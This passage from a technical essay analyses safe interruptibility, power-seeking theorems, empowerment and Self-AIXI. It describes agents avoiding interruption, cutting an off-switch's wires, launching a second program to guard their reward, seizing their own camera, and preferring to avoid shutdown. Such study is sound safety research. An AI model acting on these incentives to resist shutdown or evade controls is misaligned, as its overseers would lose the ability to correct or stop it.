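One of their examples shows how this could go wrong. An agent in room 1 can stay there for a reward of 0.9 or move to room 2 for a reward of 1, and it gets another reward of 1 for moving back. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no rescaling, moving back and forth forever is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1.8. Suppose an operator interrupts the agent on half its visits to room 2 and makes it take an action with reward 0. Moving is then worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account stays in room 1, where the operator never interrupts it.

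Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the policy it actually follows is

INT(π)(a | h) = θₜ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ · I(h)) · π(a | h).

Here I(h) indicates whether to interrupt after history h, and π_INT is the policy the agent follows when interrupted, for example one that steps back from a cliff. The number θₜ is the probability that a request to interrupt takes effect at step t.

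A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, there is a sequence of θₜ rising towards 1 for which π's value approaches the best possible value. Both values are calculated on the histories that the interrupted agent actually produces, but as if nobody would interrupt it again. The strong version requires the gap between them to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. A safely interruptible agent in the two rooms would eventually prefer to move, however often the operator had interrupted it there.

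If the agent knows its environment, the best policy for the uninterrupted task meets the definition almost trivially. In finite Markov decision processes where every state stays reachable, Q-learning also meets it, given enough exploration, because it updates its estimates using the best available next action even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action actually taken, so interruptions distort its estimates. A small change to the algorithm corrects this.

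AIXI does not meet the definition of safe interruptibility because it is not asymptotically optimal. For general environments, Orseau and Armstrong adapt an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that works from a list of all computable deterministic environments. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits the history, and occasionally acts at random for about log t steps, where t is the current time step. They prove that their version is weakly safely interruptible in every environment on the list. This history-based agent is a counterexample to the claim that any agent capable of mastering every such environment must learn to resist interruption. The proof doesn't cover environments that involve chance.

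The guarantee requires the button to fail sometimes. The agent needs occasional stretches of uninterrupted exploration, so the proof sets the probability that a request takes effect to θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). At step one million, a request still fails about 7% of the time. An operator who kept pressing would usually succeed one step later, but during a long interruption the agent would still choose about one action in fourteen itself. The button becomes 99% reliable only after about 10⁴³ steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θₜ can rise faster.

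### Ignoring the button and accepting shutdown

MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) presents the result as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that let people correct them. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) classifies it more narrowly, as a method for making an agent indifferent to some feature of its environment. The narrower description fits the theorem better, because an agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason either to disable the interrupt button or to protect it. Such an agent may cut the button's wires if that is the quickest way to a reward.

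The definition also doesn't cover permanent shutdown. An interruption replaces the agent's actions for a while, after which the history continues and the agent can go on learning. The theorem compares values along an endless history, which a machine that people have switched off for good doesn't produce. The result also holds only in the limit, so an agent can satisfy it and still avoid interruptions for any finite time.

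The result depends on how the interruption works. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place, and a button that disables the tile. The agent earns the most reward by pressing the button. This interruption is part of the environment, so Q-learning's guarantee, which applies to interruptions that override the agent's actions, does not cover it. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose actions someone else may override. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, some standard agents ignore this possibility, depending on their training objective.

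In a system with several agents, one agent can mistake another's interruption for a change in the environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) finds that conditions which guarantee safe interruptibility for agents that learn about everyone's joint actions do not guarantee it for agents that learn independently.

Indifference to interruption is sometimes undesirable. If an operator stops a robot every night at two o'clock, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can't do if it plans as though the interruption will never come. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

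Indifference to being switched off does not remove the incentive in the argument about the box and the camera either. Cohen considers an agent that plans as if its off-switch can never work. It would not resist the switch, but it might start a second program to guard its reward signal, and switching off the agent would not stop that program. Safe interruptibility avoids this problem only by assuming that the reward function is right and that the agent cannot do better by tampering with it.

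Recent proposals use "interruptibility" to mean more than Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 theorem guarantees. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites their work but also calls for overseers to be able to track and stop every task an agent has delegated. That would cover Cohen's second program if the overseers could find it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. It warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, and recommends building the controls outside the agent's reasoning. The 2016 theorem doesn't guarantee that the controls are tamper-proof or that the button works every time.

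## Do most goals over histories favour keeping options open?

In the earlier sections, whether an agent protected itself depended on the details of its goal, such as the range of its rewards or the value it gave to histories that end. Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals at once. Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for finite Markov decision processes. Turner later noticed that the core of the argument doesn't need states, because it relies on counting the outcomes an agent can bring about, and an outcome can be a whole history. The overwhelming majority of goals can favour keeping options open if they score only observations, but that majority can disappear if they also score the agent's own actions.

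### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues start with a probability distribution over reward functions, each of which gives every state a number. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the expectation runs over reward functions R from the distribution, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total, without rescaling, that the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't influence the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

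Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has power 1/2, because the agent gets the same random number forever. If the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there, its power is the expected value of the largest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). This is 2/3 for two states, 0.91 for ten and 0.999 for a thousand. If the agent can stay in one of two states but can visit the other only every second step, its power lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and is about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

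These numbers depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 in the shutdown state and 0 elsewhere, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold under most ways of reassigning the rewards.

### Symmetry, and the meaning of "most"

For each policy, we can record how often it visits each state, giving later visits less weight. The set of these records from a given starting state represents the agent's options there. State A's options contain a copy of state B's if swapping some pairs of states turns every record for B into a record for A. For example, the options in a room with two places to stay contain a copy of the options in a shutdown state, because we can swap shutdown with either place.

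When this symmetry holds, the state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and counting how many of its permutations, or shuffled versions, favour each state. At least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. This is because swapping the rewards of the matched states turns any permutation that favours the state with fewer options into one that favours the state with more, and different permutations stay different after the swap.

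"Most" here means only "at least as many", so a tie counts. The count can be strictly higher for the larger set if that set contains an additional option that is uniquely best for some reward function.

A similar theorem covers actions. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either region any other way, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. The condition is easier to meet when the agent maximises average reward, because only where it can end up matters. Such an agent tends not to end up in any one particular state, so it tends to avoid entering a shutdown state, which it can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of final situations within reach.

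An action that leads to more power isn't always the one that most goals favour. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3. Going northeast is still optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour.

### Counting outcomes instead of states

In a history-based environment with a fixed last step, each policy is a lottery over complete histories. A utility function gives each complete history a number, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. The counting argument requires only this, so it applies even if the environment isn't a Markov decision process and the agent can't see everything relevant.

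Suppose one action leaves the agent with a set A of lotteries and another leaves it with a set B. If B contains n separate copies of A, each obtained from A by swapping pairs of histories, then at least n times as many permutations of any utility function favour the second action as favour the first. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general theorem of this kind for decisions that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. The 2021 theorem corresponds to n = 1.

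Turner presented the results for histories as corollaries and did not write out full proofs. In a deterministic environment, however, every policy that doesn't randomise leads to exactly one history, so we can compare two actions by counting the histories that can follow each.

### Two pixels and three kinds of goal

A screen has two pixels and shows 00. The agent's first action either freezes the screen or keeps control of it, and leaves the image at 00. Each of the agent's next three actions selects a pixel, which flips unless the screen is frozen. Utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties and every outcome has the same chance of being the best.

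| What the goal scores | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes with control | Probability that control is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The final image | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Action-observation histories | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

A utility function over observation histories scores the whole sequence of images. After freezing, the only possible sequence is 00 at every step. With control, each of the three moves has two possible results, giving 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 sequences, all different from the frozen one. Each of the nine sequences is equally likely to be the best, so control is optimal with probability 8/9. We can also count without probabilities, starting from a single utility function that gives the nine histories different values. Those values can be assigned to the histories in 362,880 ways. Control is optimal in 322,560 of them, and freezing is optimal in the other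 40,320.

If only the final image matters, many of these sequences become equivalent. Three flips always leave an odd number of pixels switched on, so control leads to 01 or 10, while freezing leads to 00. One of these three images is the best, and control can reach two of them.

A utility function over action-observation histories also scores which pixels the agent selected. Selections have no effect on a frozen screen, but different selections still give different histories, so freezing leads to eight histories too. Each first action now has the same chance of leading to the best history.

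The gap between the first two kinds of goal grows quickly with the number of moves. With 51 moves instead of three, control can produce 2⁵¹ sequences of images, and freezing is optimal for about one utility function in 2 · 10¹⁵. The final image is still 01 or 10 with control, so the second probability stays at 2/3. An ordinary reward function adds up a score for each observation, so there are likewise far fewer such goals than utility functions over complete histories.

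Chess programs behave similarly. A program that scores positions at random still beats a copy of itself that searches less deeply. A branch with many positions is more likely to contain the best random score, so the program tends to choose moves that keep its pieces mobile.

For random utilities over action-observation histories, Turner concluded that optimal behaviour looks like random twitching. He doubted that adding chance to the environment would change this in an interesting way, but chance can make some actions optimal more often than others. Suppose one action leads to a choice between two certain histories, and another leads to a choice between two coin tosses, each with two further histories as its possible outcomes. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first action is optimal about 59% of the time, because averaging over a coin toss makes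 very high values rarer. But if one of the six histories, chosen uniformly at random, has utility 1 and the rest have 0, the second action is better two times out of three. Which action is favoured therefore depends on the distribution of utilities.

### From the count to AIXI

Turner suggested that AIXI with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than an optimal reinforcement learner with a random reward function. The counts support this suggestion but don't prove it for AIXI.

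The argument needs a last time step and finite sets of actions and observations, so that there is a finite list of histories to permute. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment. AIXI instead plans with a universal mixture, under which each action leads to a complicated lottery over histories. For the argument to apply, swapping histories would have to turn one set of these lotteries into exactly a part of another, and there is no reason to expect that when the mixture's weights are based on program length. Under the indifference prior from the section on AIXI, the agent's actions don't affect its percepts, so keeping control has no advantage.

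Turner worked with ordinary probabilities and left others to extend the work to AIXI's semimeasures. Finding the symmetries in a universal mixture is harder than handling a semimeasure's missing probability, at least if that probability represents death, because a history that ends early can count as one more outcome. If freezing the screen killed the agent, one history would end and eight would continue, so control would still be optimal with probability 8/9.

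Standard AIXI also has only one goal, to maximise the sum of its rewards. Its percepts include the rewards, so this sum is a single utility function over histories. A statement about most utility functions doesn't determine what this one favours. Suppose the image 00 gives a reward of 1 after each of the last three moves and every other image gives 0. An agent that knows this gets a total reward of 3 by freezing the screen and at most 1 by keeping control. A claim about most goals fits the versions of AIXI with general utility functions better, since their designers can choose among many goals.

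The very large ratios also depend on the agent optimising perfectly. Turner could relax this assumption slightly, but warned that the permitted error might be extremely small. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts anything within 0.1 of the best. With 51 moves, it would accept freezing for about a tenth of all utility functions instead of one in 2 · 10¹⁵. Most goals would still favour control, but by a far smaller margin.

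### Who decides which histories are different?

Critics objected that the results depend on how someone chooses to describe the environment. Pac-Man's "game over" screen might stand for a million different states that look alike, in which case most goals would favour dying.

Turner replied that the way the agent is built determines this. Its sensors determine which observations it can receive, its controls determine which actions it can send, and the world determines which observations follow which actions. If a million hidden states produce the same screen image, a goal that depends only on screen images can't distinguish between them.

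But someone still has to choose the sensors, and small choices can have large effects. Suppose the two-pixel screen also shows which pixel the agent selected last. This gives the agent no more influence over the image, but freezing the image now leads to eight observation histories, just as control does, and the probability that control is optimal drops from 8/9 to 1/2.

Turner accepts this consequence but points out that such a log is unusual, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even when they affect nothing else. A security camera wouldn't do that, because if someone destroyed a robot, its software could no longer change what the camera recorded.

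Turner is right that the count isn't subjective for an agent that already exists, because its interface is a fact about the agent. A forecast about agents that nobody has built yet has to include a guess about their interface and which parts of it their goals will depend on. If goals ignore the display of the last selection, the probability that control is optimal is again 8/9.

Goals over observations also raise the delusion box problem discussed in the section on embedded agents. For most utility functions over observation histories, an agent may best keep its options open by taking over its own camera, so that it can control what it observes regardless of what happens in front of the camera.

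### Random goals and real ones

With 51 moves, a random utility function is a list of more than 2 · 10¹⁵ unrelated numbers. No designer would write such a goal, and most ways of shuffling a sensible goal's values also produce a meaningless list. Goals that people can state have short descriptions, and considering only such goals can change the result a great deal.

Suppose every goal has the form "produce exactly this sequence of images", and each extra bit needed to write it down halves its weight. Specifying a particular sequence of 51 flips takes about 51 bits, so each such goal has a weight of around 2⁻⁵¹. There are 2⁵¹ of these goals, so their total weight is around 1. The goal "keep the image still" takes only a few bits, so it has a substantial weight by itself. The odds in favour of control therefore shrink from 2 · 10¹⁵:1 to a modest ratio that depends on the language for writing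 goals.

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to distributions that favour simple reward functions, but it shows only that most shuffled versions of such a distribution favour keeping options open. A shuffled version may no longer favour simple reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

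Thorstad makes the same point with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. The theorem could predict how real systems behave only if their training made the permuted goals reasonably likely, and it doesn't include a model of training.

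His "Dreamland" example shows that counting histories can even favour shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep, and the agent can move between them but never leave the network. In the two-pixel example, suppose an agent that freezes the screen can choose one of four pictures of sheep at each of its three moves. Freezing then leads to 4³ = 64 observation histories and keeping control leads to 8, so freezing is optimal with probability 64/72 = 8/9.

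Thorstad argues that if agents behaved this way, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If agents would not behave this way, because a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep as much the same, then counting states doesn't predict what agents do and can't show that they avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues could accept that a Dreamland would remove the danger for agents with truly random goals. But then the count measures the variety of what an agent can observe, which may have little to do with its influence over people or resources.

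### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimal behaviour. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if permuting the setting can turn every decision that leads to A into one that leads to B. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many permutations of any setting lead to B as lead to A.

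In their simplest example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry, and these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six possible orders, because four rank a fruit first. An agent that chose the outcome with the lowest utility would also survive in four, as would any agent that always picked the outcome in the same place in the ranking. The result holds because two of the three outcomes are fruits, and it doesn't require the agent to be rational. It doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its setting, because such a procedure isn't retargetable.

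The result also depends on whether the setting changes how the agent scores actions or how it scores outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose that every first action except "down" is fatal. An agent that scores the five actions directly and takes the best one will die for at least four times as many permutations as it survives. An agent that scores the final screen will usually go down, because living players can reach far more screens. The first and third rows of the two-pixel table differ in the same way.

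Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early deep-learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change in the rewards for collecting items can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to fetch a sword. From examples like this, they speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward functions.

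Whether the result carries over from games to the real world depends on which settings people use, because the theorem requires the permuted settings to belong to the set under consideration. For example, developers might retarget a system among thousands of tasks but penalise resistance to shutdown in all of them. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for something else would then produce a setting outside that set, so the system would not be retargetable in the theorem's sense and the theorem's count would not apply. This leaves open whether training can reliably instil such a penalty.

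Turner and Tadepalli note that their results don't show that people will build misaligned agents and don't apply to procedures that aren't retargetable. They also didn't see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states, although the theorem doesn't assume a finite environment. This matters for history-based theory because there are infinitely many histories without a last step.

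### How much power, and at what cost?

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This is a much stronger claim than the theorems make. He also estimated the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but he didn't present this figure as a result of the theorems.

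By 2023 he was far more sceptical. He still considered the argument about histories correct in its narrow technical claims, but called it practically irrelevant to alignment. It treats trained policies as optimal and reward functions as goals, and the previous section describes his objection to the latter. He regarded the work on retargetability as more realistic, because it treats the reward function as an input to training and doesn't require the resulting agent to want reward.

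Even for optimal agents, the count doesn't measure how much an agent would give up to keep its options. Suppose an agent must choose between a set of 1,000 outcomes and a set of 2,000, with each outcome's utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It prefers the larger set with probability 2/3. But the best of 2,000 utilities is on average only about 0.0005 higher than the best of 1,000, so a tiny penalty for choosing the larger set, or a mild objection to doing so, would usually change its choice. An agent choosing between 1,000 outcomes and being switched off has much more at stake.

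This supports Thorstad's distinction between pursuing a goal and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. An argument for existential risk has to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad notes that avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already wanted to disempower people, but it doesn't explain why the agent would want to. Disempowering people could also close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

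*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises two further objections. The first is that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, although what matters is how systems will behave given the choices designers actually make. The second is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or care why that would be wrong. This objection is weaker against the history-based version, because a utility function over histories can represent very complex values, including moral ones. But such values are vanishingly rare when utilities are drawn at random, so the first objection remains.

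### Power in a decision tree

Tarsney instead represents the agent's situation as a finite decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to outcomes. This also avoids a set of states. A history-based environment with a last time step and a finite interface fits this description because the agent chooses after each history, chance selects the next percept, and complete histories are the outcomes.

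Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function. Its distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions positive probability, and give probability zero to utility functions that value everything equally. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. He defines power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, and asks when a random agent prefers a more powerful position.

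If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to. If the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger one, so that the agent can improve slightly on any of its lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. Tarsney also allows permutations, as Turner does. When the larger set contains only a permuted copy of the smaller one, the general result is that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller.

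The two-pixel example is of this last kind, because an agent with control must flip a pixel at every move and so can't reproduce the frozen sequence. If it could also leave the image alone, it would have three choices at each move and 27 possible sequences, including the frozen one, so control would never be worse than freezing. With independent utilities and ties settled by a coin toss, the agent would keep control with probability 53/54. Tarsney similarly argues that a living agent could usually bring about whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing.

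Tarsney also shows that an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer.

To see why, suppose there are nine outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other eight are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/11, which leaves 1/11 for each of the rest. An agent that gives one outcome utility 0 and all the others 1 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 10/11 in the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and all the others 0 has an expected utility of 1/8 in the first and 3/11 in the second, so it prefers the second. Which position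 more agents prefer depends on how common each type of agent is.

The problem is smaller if an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many competitors, for which seeking power takes resources and is risky.

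He leaves open what happens if agents care about their own actions, for instance because they dislike seeking power. He expects them to remain more likely than not to choose more powerful positions, since an unknown agent is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it. This is compatible with the probability of 1/2 for goals over action-observation histories because the two claims involve different mixtures of preferences. If utility is a random score for the images plus a much smaller random score for the actions, control in the two-pixel example is still optimal with a probability close to 8/9. The probability approaches 1/2 as the action score comes to outweigh the image score.

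## Can power be measured from histories alone?

An agent that controls the two-pixel screen can bring about more sequences of images than one that has frozen it. Comparing the number of sequences works well only if chance plays no part, since a noisy action can have several outcomes. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which extends the idea to environments with chance. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations, and it requires no goals, rewards or states.

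### Counting influence in bits

The mutual information between actions A and observations O is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the observations before one knows the actions, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and it takes three bits to specify one of eight equally likely possibilities. The value of I(A; O) depends on how the agent chooses its actions, and empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing them can give. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, in an environment without chance this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations the agent can bring about.

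A frozen screen can show only one sequence of images, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Three free flips can produce eight sequences, which gives 3 bits under Capdepuy's later definition, which uses the whole sequence. The original definition uses only the last observation, and the agent can choose between two final images, 01 and 10, which gives 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* states that the two definitions agree for agents that choose all their actions in advance, but the screen with three free flips is a counterexample.

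Noise lowers these numbers. If each move flipped the intended pixel only 90% of the time and the other pixel otherwise, it would carry 0.53 bits instead of 1.

The choice of interface affects empowerment as much as it affected the count of outcomes. If the screen also displays which pixel the agent selected last, the agent has 3 bits of empowerment over the observation sequence even when the image is frozen.

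Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and conclude that an agent that maximised empowerment would naturally avoid dying. But empowerment alone can't distinguish a dead agent from a helpless one, because an agent in front of a frozen screen also has 0 bits of empowerment, although it still receives percepts.

### A history in place of a state

How much an agent can influence usually depends on its situation. The standard approach is to compute empowerment separately for each state of the environment. In history-based theory, one fixes a history h instead and considers only what can follow it:

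E(h) = max I(A → O | h),

where the maximum runs over all policies. The arrow stands for directed information, which counts only influence from actions on later observations. Ordinary mutual information would also count influence in the other direction, for example when an agent copies what it sees.

With the door that opens on every third press, the agent's empowerment depends on the history. If the agent has pressed twice since the door last opened, its next action decides whether the door opens, so it has 1 bit of empowerment over the next observation. After no presses or one press, its next action can't open the door, so it has 0 bits. Over the next three steps, the agent can produce two different sequences of observations after no presses, three after one press and four after two, which gives 1, 1.58 and 2 bits.

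An agent that remembers only its last observation would underestimate its influence. If it has been pressing and waiting at random and now sees a closed door, a press will open the door with probability 0.4. Given only that observation, its one-step empowerment is about 0.25 bits. An agent that knows the whole history has 1 bit in 40% of these cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.4 bits. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the context never lowers average empowerment.

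These figures assume that the agent knows how the door works. AIXI would have to use its universal mixture instead, so its estimate would depend on its prior. Under the indifference prior, which makes actions irrelevant to percepts, AIXI would estimate its empowerment at 0 bits after every history, even if it controlled everything it could see.

### Influence in both directions

Observations also influence actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines an agent's plasticity as the maximum, over a given set of environments, of the information that its observations carry to its later actions. Since agents and environments are both functions on histories, swapping actions and observations turns an agent into an environment and the reverse. The agent's empowerment therefore equals the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment.

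The paper's main theorem concerns one particular agent in one particular environment, so both quantities now measure the information that actually flows between them. Over the same n steps, they add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations. This gives

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n · log₂ min(|A|, |O|),

where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (The printed bound counts one step too few. For a single step it would be zero, although an environment that copies a random binary action receives 1 bit.)

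With binary actions and observations, at most 10 bits in total can flow between agent and environment over ten steps. If the agent acts at random and the environment copies every action, all 10 bits flow from agent to environment and plasticity is zero. In the paper's example, a mouse lives in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not influence it. The levers become more reliable towards the right, and in the last room the mouse controls the light completely but learns nothing new from it.

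The trade-off applies only within the same stretch of time, so a powerful agent can still learn by alternating between observing and controlling. Plasticity in this sense also differs from learning. In a deterministic environment, past actions determine every observation, so plasticity is zero for every agent, including one that has just worked out how the door behaves. Adding more deterministic environments to the set doesn't change this, because plasticity is defined for one environment at a time.

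### Self-AIXI

Some authors go further and argue that a universal agent would maximise its own empowerment. Their argument is about Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Self-AIXI replaces most of AIXI's search through possible futures with a prediction of its own behaviour.

Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which serves as a model of itself. It estimates the value of taking each action now and behaving as ζ predicts from then on, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It then updates the policies' weights by the same rule that AIXI applies to environments after each percept, so the next estimate is based on slightly better behaviour.

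Suppose an agent knows that its left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and its right lever gives 0.9. Its self-model contains two policies with equal weights, one that pulls left 90% of the time and one that pulls right 90% of the time, so the agent expects an average reward of 0.70 per step. It pulls right, because the right lever gives more now and the predicted future is the same either way. That action shifts the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the second policy and raises the expected reward to 0.83 per step. Although the agent always pulls right, its expected reward can never rise above 0.86, because neither policy in its self-model pulls right more than 90% of the time.

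Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies it considers. With this and a second assumption, they prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's tends to zero. In experiments with practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

The second assumption rules out a trap. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.1 per step, while two "down" actions in a row give no reward themselves but lead to a reward of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rescaling, going up forever is worth 1 and going down twice is worth 8.1. But if the self-model assigns a probability below about 1.4% to a second "down" after the first, the agent values a single "down" less than "up". It keeps going up and never learns that it would have gone down again.

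To exclude such cases, the proof assumes a limit on the self-model's shortfall, the amount by which its value falls below the best value. With this discount factor, the shortfall after an untried action must be less than 11% larger than after the action taken. In the example, the shortfall is 7.1 after "up" and 8 after "down" if the self-model rules out a second "down", a difference of 13%. Catt and colleagues conjecture that their assumption holds except in some exotic cases.

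Later work has questioned both assumptions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that the original proof doesn't construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for some computable environment and some choice of universal machine, Self-AIXI doesn't converge to AIXI, and that planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes occasional random actions, which make the agent nearly optimal in the long run without these assumptions. In the example, one random "down" would be enough, because the agent would then choose the second "down" itself.

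### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions. The agent now maximises

Q(h, a) − λ · ln[π\*(a | h) / ζ(a | h)],

where Q is Self-AIXI's estimate of the action's value, π\* is the optimal policy and λ is a weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the original agent. Averaged over the optimal policy's actions, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π\*‖ζ), a measure of how badly the self-model predicts the optimal policy. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise.

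The link to empowerment comes from a standard approximation. Let z be the agent's next k actions and h′ the history that results. The mutual information between them is the average of ln[p(z | h′) / p(z | h)]. Since p(z | h′) is often hard to compute, one replaces it with an approximation q, which gives

E[ln(q(z | h′) / p(z | h))] = I(z; h′ | h) − E[ln(p(z | h′) / q(z | h′))].

The left side is the "variational" estimate. The last term is again a divergence, so the estimate can't exceed the true mutual information. Hayashi and Takahashi use the optimal policy for p(z | h′) and the self-model for q. The last term then becomes the sum of D(π\*‖ζ) over the next k steps. They conclude that as the self-model approaches the optimal policy, the agent maximises its variational empowerment.

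The algebra is correct given the substitution, but the divergence is only the error in the estimate. Reducing it brings the estimate closer to the mutual information without giving the agent more influence. Suppose the screen is frozen, the optimal policy always selects the first pixel, and the self-model assigns that action probability 0.8. The estimate for one step is then −0.32 bits. It rises to 0 as the self-model improves, while the agent's actual empowerment stays at 0.

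The substitution also removes the maximum from the definition of empowerment. That maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, but here the optimal policy chooses them. If both that policy and the environment are deterministic, the agent's actions are fully predictable and carry 0 bits of information, even when the screen works and empowerment is 3 bits.

Hayashi and Takahashi assume that the divergence tends to zero because Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. But Catt and colleagues' theorem, where it applies, shows only that the two agents' values converge. If two actions are equally good, AIXI could always take one and Self-AIXI the other. Their values would then agree, but the divergence wouldn't tend to zero.

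If the divergence vanishes, the self-model matches the optimal policy. The logarithm is then zero for every action that policy takes, so the term has no effect and the agent follows AIXI's policy. In the earlier example where the image 00 earns a reward, AIXI gets 3 by freezing the screen and at most 1 by keeping control. An agent that has converged to AIXI therefore freezes the screen, which reduces its empowerment to zero.

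Before convergence, the term can affect behaviour, but it only compares the probabilities that the optimal policy and the self-model assign to an action. It doesn't measure how many options the action leaves open. The direction of its effect is also unclear, because the paper introduces λ as positive and later treats it as negative. Suppose the optimal policy freezes the screen with probability 0.9 and the self-model assigns freezing a probability of 0.8. With λ = 1, the term is −0.12 for freezing and +0.69 for keeping control, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. A negative λ pushes it towards that policy, and so towards freezing.

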